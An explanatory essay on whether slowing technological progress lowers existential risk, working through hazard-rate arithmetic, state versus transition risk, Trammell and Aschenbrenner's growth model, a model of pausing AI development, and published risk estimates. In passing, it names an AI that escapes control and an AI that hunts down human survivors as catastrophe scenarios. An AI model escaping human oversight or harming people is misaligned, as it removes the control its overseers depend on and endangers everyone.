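# Does slower technological progress reduce existential risk?

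## Hazard rates, cumulative risk and survival

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. An asteroid could cause one, but most people who study existential risk worry more about human-made catastrophes, which depend on technology. Nobody could have ended civilisation with the tools of 1800. Nuclear weapons may have changed that, and engineered pathogens may change it further. Less new technology, or the same technology later, would therefore seem to mean less danger.

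Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, trace the idea that slower technological progress reduces existential risk back at least to "The Limits to Growth", the Club of Rome's 1972 report, and also find it in calls to pause AI development. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which may destroy the civilisation that draws them. In this analogy, the obvious way to avoid drawing a destructive ball is to stop drawing.

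A line of formal work, most of it by economists, disputes this. In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Aschenbrenner writes that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Understanding the disagreement requires a little probability theory.

### From a yearly chance to a chance of survival

The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, following the economist Nicholas Stern, use a rate of 0.1 percent a year for the present day, which is better read as a convention than as a measurement. A civilisation that faces this rate every year has a 0.999 chance of surviving one year and a 0.999 × 0.999 chance of surviving two. Multiplying by 0.999 for each further year gives a chance of about 90 percent for a century, about 37 percent for a millennium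 and roughly 1 in 22,000 for ten thousand years, and the chance approaches zero as the period grows without limit.

Multiplying year by year becomes awkward once the hazard rate changes, so the models work in continuous time. Write δ for the hazard rate and S for the probability of having survived so far, which starts at 1. Over a short interval dt, S falls by δ × S × dt: the hazard, times the chance that there is still a civilisation to lose. Solving that equation over all future time gives

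S = exp(−X), where X = ∫ δ(t) dt from now to infinity.

X is the cumulative risk, the hazard rate added up over all future time. S is then the survival probability, the chance that no human-made existential catastrophe ever happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural catastrophes out of the sum, so "survival" here means lasting until a natural existential catastrophe. They cite an estimate that these occur at a rate below one in 870,000 a year.

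Cumulative risk is close to the probability of catastrophe when it is small, but it is not itself a probability and can exceed 1. In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent, because some of the later hazard falls on worlds where the catastrophe has already happened. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39.

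Because the survival probability depends exponentially on X, reducing X by 0.1 multiplies that probability by about 1.1, whatever the rest of X is. The absolute gain is large if the rest is small, but zero if the rest is infinite, because the survival probability is then zero either way. Making this century safer makes humanity likely to last longer in both cases, but it raises the chance of lasting indefinitely only if the total risk over later centuries is finite.

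### How fast the hazard has to fall

If the hazard rate is constant and above zero, cumulative risk X grows without limit. At 0.1 percent a year, X passes 1 after a thousand years and 10 after ten thousand. Cutting the rate to one in a million a year lengthens the expected wait for a catastrophe from a thousand years to a million, which most people would think well worth having, but the long-run survival probability S is still zero. For S to be positive, the hazard rate has to keep falling towards zero, and quickly enough that X stays finite.

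Two hypothetical hazard rates both start at 0.1 percent a year and halve over the first century. The first falls roughly in inverse proportion to time (the 1/t pattern), reaching a third of its starting value after two centuries and a tenth after nine. The second declines exponentially, halving every century.

| Hazard rate, starting at 0.1% a year | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
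|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Falls like 1/t | 93% | 79% | 63% | 0 |
| Halves every century | 93% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

A civilisation on the middle row's path grows safer every year and has a better than even chance of lasting ten thousand years, but its long-run survival probability is zero. Each tenfold increase in elapsed time adds about 0.23 to its cumulative risk, which grows past any limit for the same reason that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. In that sum, the third and fourth terms together exceed a half, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. On the bottom row, each century adds half as much risk as the century before, so X never exceeds 0.144.

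Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that if the hazard rate falls like t to the power −κ, cumulative risk is finite only when κ is greater than 1. Survival can still be unlikely when κ is only slightly above 1. On the table's hundred-year scale, κ = 1.1 gives a cumulative risk of 1 and a survival probability of 37 percent, while κ = 2 gives 0.1 and 90 percent.

Over the first century, the three rows of the table differ by three percentage points. Decades without a catastrophe would therefore give almost no evidence of which kind of path the world is on, even though the paths have completely different long-run outcomes. Long-run survival probability is also a demanding standard. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries could reasonably be indifferent between the second row and the third.

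### Danger from standing still and danger from moving

A single hazard rate does not show where the danger comes from. State risk accumulates for as long as a given level of technology lasts. Transition risk comes from developing new technology and accumulates with each advance. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's "Superintelligence" (2014), which uses the term "step risk" for the second kind. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "transition risk" in "The Precipice".

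Asteroids are the clearest example of state risk. If nobody deflects it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could. A standing nuclear arsenal is a human-made risk that works in much the same way. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (conference slides with the same title as their paper), Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give as examples of transition risk a frontier virology laboratory and building an AI whose effects are immediate and unknown.

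The same technology can create both transition risk and state risk. A laboratory that makes a new virus creates a transition risk while the work goes on. If the method then spreads, the possibility that somebody will use it is a state risk, which may last for decades. Gan makes a similar distinction for AI. In his account, a model poses a risk every month it stays in use, whereas the risk from training a stronger one is proportional to how far capability advances, however long that takes. He compares this to mountaineering, where each day spent high up is dangerous and so is each stretch climbed.

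State risk grows with the number of years spent at a dangerous level of technology. Transition risk creates no general presumption for or against taking longer, as the EA Forum entry points out. It depends on whether haste makes the particular step more dangerous.

It is much less clear how much of the world's present danger is state risk and how much is transition risk. The EA Forum entry argues that most of it is transition risk, because human-made risks dominate and tend to be of that kind. That seems too quick, since an arsenal is also human-made, and its cumulative danger grows every year it exists. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, he similarly judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the transition risk of creating it. Anyone who accepts that judgement has a coherent reason to go slowly, provided that going slowly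 makes the transition safer.

### Stagnation, slowdown, pause and acceleration

Arguments about the pace of technology often mix up several different proposals. A family living in a house while builders replace its old wiring, room by room, faces two kinds of risk. The old wiring could start a fire on any night (a state risk), and the builders could make a dangerous mistake in any room (a transition risk).

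- Stagnation means that technology stops advancing for good. The builders leave and never come back, and the family lives on with whatever wiring it has.
- In a slowdown technology still advances. The builders come two days a week instead of five.
- A pause ends. Work stops for the winter and resumes in spring.
- Acceleration is faster movement through some range of technology levels, with every level still passed in the same order. A second crew joins for the upstairs rooms, and the builders do the same rooms in the same sequence, only sooner.

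In Gan's accounting, a slowdown spreads the same advances over a longer period, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. During a pause, transition risk stops but state risk continues. Only stagnation permanently prevents the remaining advances, which removes both their dangers and any protection they would have brought.

A proof that stagnation is fatal would not by itself count against the Future of Life Institute's letter, which asked for a six-month pause. The letter also concerned only AI, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider speeding up all technologies together. They grant that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens might do more good than any change in overall speed.

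### The time of perils

If the hazard rate is substantial today and S is above zero, the hazard rate must fall later. The time of perils hypothesis is that the hazard rate is high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute its famous expression to the astronomer Carl Sagan, and name the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord among those who have explored its implications for people concerned with the distant future.

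How long civilisation can expect to last depends heavily on whether the hazard rate eventually falls. As a rough example, if the rate is 0.1 percent a year for two more centuries and one in a million a year afterwards, those two centuries add 0.2 to cumulative risk. Civilisation has about an 82 percent chance of surviving them, and can then expect to last roughly a million years. If the rate stays at 0.1 percent, it can expect to last a thousand years. A constant rate of one in a million still makes S, the probability of surviving indefinitely, zero, so models of long-run survival need the rate to keep falling. Over the horizons people usually have in mind, there is little difference between a rate that stays at one in a million and one that keeps falling.

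The arithmetic shows that if present danger is high, a very long future is possible only if the danger is temporary. It gives no evidence that the danger is temporary, which is an empirical question. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that defenders of the hypothesis mostly assert it. In an earlier paper, Aschenbrenner proposed an economic reason for it, namely that humanity may have become advanced enough to destroy itself before becoming rich enough to spend much on safety.

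People draw opposite conclusions from the hypothesis. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out the case for caution before arguing against it. According to that case, technology has so far raised the risk through nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI, and faster progress could raise it further, so concern for the long term favours slower progress. But someone who thinks that safety will follow the dangerous period can start from the same hypothesis and want to reach safety sooner.

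### Two opposite answers about stopping

The models differ most on permanent stagnation, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive opposite conclusions about it in one paper, under different assumptions. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and every level carries some danger, stagnation keeps the hazard rate constant above zero, so cumulative risk grows without limit and survival is impossible. If all the danger instead comes from making advances, the hazard ends when the advances stop, and stagnation is the safest path.

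The algebra is sound in both cases, but the conclusion depends on whether the present level of technology is assumed to be dangerous in itself. The abstract of a December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) objects that a growing literature assumes stagnation is perfectly safe. The writer Lewis Anslow, cited in *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, goes further and calls it a fallacy to treat stagnation as the safer course. That criticism is fair to people who never considered state risk, but less fair to Bostrom, who considered it and judged it small. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* also concedes that the choice sets one risk against another and could go either way.

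A hypothetical example shows how much the result depends on the assumption. Suppose a society needs twenty more advances to reach a level of technology at which all danger ends, and each advance adds 0.05 to cumulative risk. If there is no other danger, the society has a 37 percent chance of surviving if it continues and is certain to survive if it stops. Now suppose the present level of technology also carries a state risk of 0.1 percent a year. A society that stops has a 37 percent chance of surviving the first thousand years, and its chance of survival keeps falling after that. A society that continues has a 37 percent chance of reaching the safe level, reduced by whatever state risk it faces on the way, but it faces no further risk once it arrives.

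## Why more time at a dangerous level of technology means more risk

The case against slowing down is simplest when all danger is state risk and nobody acts to reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from such a model in the December 2024 version of their paper. A single number, A, represents the world's level of technology, and the hazard rate δ depends only on A. Technology rises continuously and without limit, and every level carries some danger.

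A level of technology here includes protective tools as well as dangerous ones. At some level, many people may know how to engineer pathogens, while doctors can detect new diseases early and develop vaccines against them. δ rises if the next inventions add more danger than protection, and falls if they do the opposite. The model allows any pattern of rises and falls.

### Adding up risk by level instead of by year

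Summing the hazard rate over levels of technology instead of years gives the same cumulative risk and makes the effect of speed much easier to see.

If a technician has to walk through a row of radioactively contaminated rooms, her dose in each room is its dose rate multiplied by the time she spends there. She can't change the dose rates or skip a room, so her total dose depends only on her pace, and walking faster through any room lowers it.

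Levels of technology work like the rooms. If a level carries a hazard of 0.2 percent a year and the world takes ten years to pass through it, that level adds 0.02 to cumulative risk. If the world takes five years, it adds 0.01. In continuous time, technology advances by dA = speed × dt over a short interval dt, so dt = dA / speed. Substituting this into the definition of cumulative risk gives

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ [δ(A) / speed(A)] dA.

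The first integral runs over time, and the second over levels of technology from today's level up. Speed(A) is how fast technology is advancing when it reaches level A. The two integrals are equal as long as technology never stops or goes backwards, because it then passes every level exactly once.

In the second integral, an acceleration changes only the speeds. The world still passes through the same levels, with the same hazard rate at each. Dividing a positive hazard rate by a larger speed gives a smaller number, so X falls at every level the world passes more quickly and stays the same at the others. This is true whether the hazard rate is rising or falling, and however high it gets. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Bostrom and Ord had already made the point informally.

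As an illustration, suppose that at today's pace the world faces a hazard of 0.2 percent a year for 200 years and is safe afterwards. (In the model the hazard never quite reaches zero, but it can become small enough to ignore.)

| Pace of technology | Years of danger | Cumulative risk | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double speed | 100 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Today's speed | 200 | 0.4 | 67% |
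| Half speed | 400 | 0.8 | 45% |
| Stopped for good | No end | Infinite | 0 |

### Leaps, accelerations and stagnation

Suppose the world suddenly acquired the technology it would otherwise have had fifty years later, then progressed at the usual pace. Everything that would have followed would happen fifty years sooner, and the world would skip the fifty years of hazard in between. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this as cutting a slice out of the hazard curve. In the illustration, a fifty-year leap lowers cumulative risk by 0.1 and raises the survival probability from 67 to 74 percent.

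A temporary acceleration shortens the time the world spends at dangerous levels of technology but doesn't eliminate it. In one year at double speed, the world makes two years' worth of ordinary progress and so avoids one year of exposure. At a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, that lowers cumulative risk by 0.002. The reduction is proportional to the hazard rate, so speeding up helps most when the world is most dangerous, which is when most people would instinctively want to slow down.

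These gains depend on the world staying ahead of its old schedule. Suppose a crash programme raises the level of technology for ten years, then technology returns to where it would have been anyway. The world has spent ten years at a higher level instead of the original one, without saving any time. If the hazard is 0.2 percent a year at the original level and 0.3 percent at the higher one, the programme adds 0.01 to cumulative risk. If the hazard at the higher level is instead 0.1 percent, the programme reduces cumulative risk by 0.01. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore class the effect of a temporary rise in the level of technology as ambiguous. A burst of research funding may have only this temporary effect, if it brings forward discoveries that were coming anyway and progress is slower afterwards.

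If cumulative risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration does not change the probability of long-run survival, but a permanent one can. In the earlier example, the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent a year and falls like 1/t. This would happen if technology grew linearly and the hazard were inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grew with the square of time instead, the hazard would fall like 1/t², and the survival probability would rise from zero to 90 percent.

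However, that requires the new speed to exceed the old one by a factor that grows without limit, and it is hard to think of a policy that could achieve this. Permanently doubling the speed would not be enough, since half of an infinite total is still infinite. Doubling would still be useful over shorter periods. On the 1/t path, it would raise the chance of lasting ten thousand years from 63 to 77 percent.

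If progress stops, the world never leaves its present level of technology. As Aschenbrenner writes, "we would simply stagnate at this high level of risk", so a catastrophe is certain eventually. The harm takes a long time to appear. In the illustration, a society that stops has a 67 percent chance of lasting 200 years, a 14 percent chance of lasting a thousand, and a 2 percent chance of lasting two thousand. A society that continues at today's speed has the same chance of lasting 200 years, but is safe after that.

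### A year of delay at different levels

Gan uses the same change of variable in his model of AI development. The dangerous period runs from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

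Gan considers what happens if safety research achieves nothing during this period, so that extra time brings no extra protection. He compares several rules that each delay some milestone in AI development by as much as a year. One cuts the share of computing power used to make AI more capable from 50 percent to 7.7 percent, which raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another requires laboratories to do their research with models from 21 months earlier. It raises the probability by 16.8 points, because it slows progress mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous.

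A twelve-month pause at the beginning instead lowers the probability by 4.7 points. The early models carry little hazard, so pausing then adds little risk. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, which lets the laboratory pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. If the pause starts after about month 13, the hazard during the pause outweighs that gain.

The pause therefore fits the argument for speed better than its name suggests, because it replaces time at dangerous levels of technology with time at a relatively safe one. This benefit depends on computing power continuing to grow during the pause. Otherwise, the laboratory would resume at its old pace, and the pause would only add exposure to risk unless people learned something from it. Gan also warns that catching up very quickly could be dangerous if the risk of each advance increases with speed.

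### Why a safer path can look more dangerous

If technology is currently advancing towards more dangerous levels, accelerating it will make the hazard rate rise sooner.

Suppose that at the usual pace the world faces a hazard of 0.1 percent a year for fifty years, then 0.4 percent a year for a hundred years, and is then safe. The table compares this path with two faster ones. In the second row, the world skips the first fifty years. In the third, it goes through both periods twice as fast.

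| Hypothetical path | Chance of lasting 50 years | 100 years | 150 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | 95% | 78% | 64% | 64% |
| Fifty-year leap | 82% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Double speed | 88% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Both faster paths give a better chance of long-run survival than the usual pace, but a worse chance at first. The chance of survival stays lower for more than ninety years on the double-speed path and for nearly 140 years after the leap, so someone born just after the leap could live their whole life in a world it had made more dangerous.

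In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this a possible "illusion of risky growth". People who feared the acceleration would be right about the danger to themselves and their children, but wrong to assume that a higher hazard rate now means a lower chance of survival in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down, but in this model, people who care most about the distant future should want it to go faster.

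### Replaying the century since 1924

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a large shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, since nobody had nuclear weapons, and the reset might look like a great improvement if only the next year's risk mattered.

But unless technology then stood still, the world would have to go through the following century again, with its nuclear stand-offs, heavily polluting industrialisation and dangerous biotechnology. Every level of technology between 1924 and today would count twice in the sum. If each pass through that century carried a 10 percent chance of catastrophe (a made-up figure), the world would have less than an even chance of surviving seven passes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that with enough replays a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

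The thought experiment is useful because it shows that a lower hazard rate alone does not make a lower level of technology safer. Its weak point is the assumption that the second passage would be as dangerous as the first. Survivors who remembered the Cuban missile crisis might handle a similar crisis better or avoid it altogether. The model rules this out because its hazard rate depends only on the level of technology.

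### Where the argument could fail

The same assumption matters for stagnation. In the model, the hundredth year at a given level of technology is exactly as dangerous as the first. But governments might get better at managing a dangerous technology, through treaties and habits of restraint, without inventing anything new. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.2 percent a year and halves every fifty years for this reason alone. A society that stayed at that level of technology forever would face a cumulative risk of about 0.14, and its survival probability would be 87 percent instead of zero. Experience could also increase the danger, if people became careless or more groups acquired the same weapons. Catastrophe under stagnation is therefore certain only if the danger persists, which is much harder to establish than that the danger exists today. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relax this part of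 the model later in their paper by letting a richer society spend more on safety.

As Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, the argument also requires everything that affects the hazard rate to speed up together, and few real policies come close to doing that. A government that doubles its spending on AI research gets more advanced AI with the same vaccines and institutions as before. That combination would never have occurred at the usual pace, so the original hazard curve doesn't show how dangerous it is, and the policy could raise or lower risk.

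The model also leaves out any risk from making discoveries. Without that risk, no speed is too high, and fast enough technological progress can bring cumulative risk as close to zero as one likes. Few people would accept this conclusion about a virology laboratory. In the abstract of their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead refer to a risk-minimising growth rate, which they describe as typically positive and possibly high. They claim that prosperity and safety do not conflict only when growth is below that rate.

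The argument also depends on an unlimited time horizon. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, includes a reader's question about whether speeding up would still make sense if the world were only at the beginning of the rise in risk. It also raises the possibility that the argument fails if the peak is high enough. If the world is going to cross the peak anyway, a higher peak only makes it more important to cross quickly. The objection is stronger as a reason to stop before risk rises. Suppose today's hazard were only 0.01 percent a year, and the peak ahead would add 3 to cumulative risk, leaving a 5 percent chance of getting past it. At every date for the next 30,000 years, a society that stopped would be more likely to still exist than one that went on. After that, the society that went on would have better odds. Many people would consider 30,000 years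 long enough to justify stopping.

The argument also depends on safety lying ahead, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the model gives no reason to think it does. If technology has so far made the world more dangerous, they write, following this model alone would mean accelerating "on the blind hope that the associated risk trend eventually reverses". They answer at this stage that acceleration can't reduce the chance of long-run survival. Going faster makes humanity more likely to reach safety if it lies ahead. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and speed mostly affects when it happens.

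But the timing of an existential catastrophe could matter a great deal. Suppose that, at the usual pace of technological progress, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year for the next century and 1 percent a year forever after. The probability of surviving forever is zero at any pace. At the usual pace, civilisation can expect to last about another 186 years. Doubling the pace would reduce that to 144 years, halving the pace would extend it to 263, and stopping at today's level of technology would extend it to 1,000.

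## How dangerous it would be to stop at today's technology

If technology stopped advancing tomorrow, nuclear arsenals would still exist and the climate would still be warming, but nobody would build an AI far more capable than today's or discover an easier way to make a deadly virus. Risk would accumulate over time only from the dangers that remain. A society that stopped could be in serious trouble within a few centuries if those dangers are large, or could last for many times the length of recorded history if they are very small.

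Nobody has measured the risk that would remain if technology stopped advancing today. Most published estimates instead give the probability of a catastrophe over the next century if technology keeps advancing. To use them here, one has to separate the risk posed by existing technology from the risk posed by future technology.

### Where 0.1 percent a year comes from

In his 2007 review of the economics of climate change, Stern discounted the future by the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it, which he set at 0.1 percent a year. He thought it wrong to care less about people merely because they will live later, but without any discounting, benefits that last forever can add up to infinity. He did not derive the 0.1 percent figure from the dangers of nuclear weapons or any other particular technology.

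Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the parameters of a simulation so that its present-day hazard would match Stern's figure of 0.1 percent. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and its 75th year represents the present. From that year on, the survival probability is about 65 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 0.43. Because the simulation was set up to match Stern's figure, its result is not evidence that the figure is right.

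### What a record of survival can show

The strongest evidence concerns natural dangers. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), whose bound Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, reasoned from how long humans and their ancestors have survived. The genus Homo is about two million years old. If the natural extinction rate were one in 870,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be exp(−2,000,000/870,000), or about 10 percent. At a much higher rate, the genus would have been very unlikely to survive, so the true rate is probably lower. Even at the bound, natural extinction adds only about 0.001 to cumulative risk over a thousand years.

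Human-made dangers have too short a history for this method. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the same 10 percent standard, surviving those years rules out only hazards above about 2.8 percent a year. The world would have had a 92 percent chance of surviving this long with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and a 99.8 percent chance with a hazard of 0.002 percent. Its survival is therefore little evidence for one rate over the other, even though they differ by a factor of fifty. Estimates of human-made risk rest mostly on judgement as a result.

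### Ord's one in six

The best-known estimates are in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his best guess at the chance that each of several dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The rough sorting in the right-hand column below is not his.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for 100 years | Would it remain if technology stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
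| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Partly |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mostly not |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | Partly |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | Mostly not |

These add up to about 19 percent, a little more than Ord's overall figure of one in six. AI and engineered pandemics make up 70 percent of the sum, and the "other" and "unforeseen" rows another 28 percent. The four dangers that would clearly remain make up less than 2 percent of the sum. Together they amount to 0.3 percent a century, or 0.003 percent a year, about a thirtieth of Stern's figure.

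Spreading one in six evenly over a century gives about 0.18 percent a year, but most of that risk comes from things nobody has built yet, which a society that stopped would never build. The figure therefore doesn't support Stern's 0.1 percent as an estimate for such a society, or show that it is cautious. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* cites two other high estimates: the astronomer Martin Rees's 50 percent chance of civilisational collapse by 2100, and a median of 19 percent for extinction by 2100 among participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford. Neither is an estimate of the danger of stopping, and Rees's is for collapse, which people might survive.

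Aschenbrenner opens his case against stagnation with three risks: extreme climate change, an engineered pathogen that spreads silently before killing everyone, and an AI that escapes control. He says the last two are things people might one day be able to make. But the threats he says would eventually destroy a stagnant society are nuclear war and environmental catastrophe. Ord puts the risk from each at about one in a thousand per century.

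Engineered pandemics are the hardest risk to classify. Laboratories can already make some pathogens more deadly or more transmissible, and in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord says that the record of pathogens escaping from laboratories is much worse than people realise. He also says that new biological techniques quickly come within reach of people with less skill and simpler equipment. They could keep spreading this way for decades after the last discovery. If a halt removed none of the one in 30 risk that Ord assigns to engineered pandemics, the remaining hazard would be about 0.037 percent a year instead of 0.003. Pathogens provide a better case than nuclear weapons for arguing that stopping now would be dangerous.

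The "other" row is also mixed, covering nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments, which a halt would largely prevent, and dystopian political systems, which might need no new invention. Ord's figures cover more than extinction because he also counts a permanent dystopia or an unrecoverable collapse as an existential catastrophe.

Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a response to his book, argues that even this range is too narrow and that uncertainty about the order of magnitude may be appropriate. It also suggests that Ord's figure for other environmental damage is too high. A lower figure would reduce the remaining hazard further, although the response suggests that nuclear war and climate change may be more dangerous than other environmental damage.

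In the 2024 talk, Ord declined to publish new numbers because none of his estimates had changed enough to alter the rounded figures. He thought climate risk had fallen because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, and scientists had become more confident that warming would not be extreme. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States, and a collapse in funding for arms-control work. He saw large changes that raised the risks from pandemics and AI, and others that lowered them. In an interview for The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, he still put the total existential risk for this century at roughly one in six.

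### A tournament of forecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute made a more systematic attempt with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts made predictions, argued about them in teams and revised them. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median answers for 2100. "Catastrophe" means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

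| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% |

The institute asked separately about extinction from all causes, and the risks from individual causes add up to less than half of that 1 percent total. The pathogen figures come from a single survey after the tournament, without the tournament's months of discussion, because funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

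The superforecasters gave much lower numbers than Ord, but they agreed with him that AI is several times more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. The experts were more worried, with a median of 6 percent for extinction by 2100 and 20 percent for catastrophe, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 3 percent.

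The forecasters also gave probabilities for earlier dates, which allow a better estimate of present danger than sorting by cause does. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2030 was 0.01 percent, or 0.0012 percent a year over about eight years. Their median for 2050 was 0.3 percent, which implies roughly 0.015 percent a year between 2030 and 2050. They therefore expected the annual risk to rise about twelvefold as new technology arrived. AI specialists expected the risk from AI to rise even more steeply, from about 0.002 percent a year before 2030 to about 0.05 percent a year over the following two decades. Subtracting one median from another is crude, and few people can reliably distinguish one chance in ten thousand from one in a hundred thousand. Still, both groups clearly expected most of the danger to come after 2030.

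In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. This also suggests that they expected the danger to come from technology that did not exist in 2022.

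It is hard to say how far to trust any of these numbers. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the longer-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best also tended to give the lowest risks. This might mean that better forecasters worry less, or that superforecasters, who form a small community and often talk to each other, are good at guessing each other's opinions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

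### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The superforecasters' 9 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.12 percent a year, very close to Stern's figure. A rate of 0.1 percent a year is therefore quite believable for an event that kills more than 800 million people. For extinction, the same forecasters' estimates imply an annual rate nearly ten times lower over the century, and about a hundred times lower before 2030.

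The gap between the odds of catastrophe and the odds of extinction is widest for the dangers that already exist. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more than fifty times as likely as nuclear extinction, but an AI catastrophe only about six times as likely as extinction from AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that a nuclear war would probably leave at least 5,000 people alive, because some people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive the blasts and probably the nuclear winter that followed. An AI trying to kill everyone could search for those survivors. Ord similarly says that there is no scientifically known way for a war with current arsenals to cause human extinction, and he has seen no convincing account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. He adds that the arsenals are likely to grow, perhaps by a lot.

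At the tournament's rate, a society that stopped at today's technology could expect a nuclear catastrophe about once every two thousand years. That would be terrible, and it is a good reason to reduce arsenals. But it reduces the chance of long-run survival only to the extent that such a war kills everyone, prevents recovery or sends the survivors back through the dangerous levels of technology.

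### How long a halt would have to last

Suppose a society could stop for good at a constant hazard s, or carry on through all the dangerous levels of technology and take on a cumulative risk X in total. The halt adds as much risk as the crossing after

T = X / s years.

Suppose, for example, that the cumulative hazard of continuing to develop technology is X = 0.43, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. A society that stopped at today's technology would accumulate the same hazard after T years. T is 430 years if the hazard of stopping is 0.1 percent a year, and about 21,500 years if it is 0.002 percent, which is Ord's estimate for nuclear war and climate change together. At the lower rate, the stopped society would have a 90 percent chance of lasting five thousand years, compared with only about 65 percent for the society that continued.

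The figure of 21,500 years, however, combines a low estimate of present danger with a crossing risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculated from a much higher estimate. If every hazard in their simulation were fifty times smaller, X would shrink to 0.0086, s would shrink by the same factor, and T would still be 430 years. General optimism or pessimism about existential risk therefore does not change T, which depends on how much danger lies ahead relative to how much exists now.

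Taking both numbers from the same source is more consistent. In the table, "crossing" means the total risk over the next hundred years for Ord, and the total risk of extinction by 2100 for the superforecasters.

| Illustration | Hazard during the halt, per year | Risk of crossing, X | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation | 0.1% | 0.43 | 430 years |
| Their crossing, Ord's nuclear and climate risk | 0.002% | 0.43 | 21,500 years |
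| Ord, clearly existing dangers only | 0.003% | 0.18 | about 6,000 years |
| Ord, all engineered pandemics counted as existing | 0.037% | 0.18 | about 500 years |
| Superforecasters, using their 2030 forecast as present hazard | 0.0012% | 0.01 | about 800 years |

The last three rows assume that the dangerous period ends after about a century. If it lasts longer, X and the break-even time are both larger. Moving Ord's estimate for pathogens from "still to come" to "already here" shortens the break-even time from about 6,000 years to 500.

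Thorstad uses a simple model in which humanity faces the same risk r in every century and each century it survives is equally valuable. The future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries. Constant risk is a natural assumption for a world that has stopped inventing things, though a doubtful one for a world that hasn't. A stagnant society's future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20 percent a century, and about 320 centuries if it is the 0.3 percent that remains in Ord's table.

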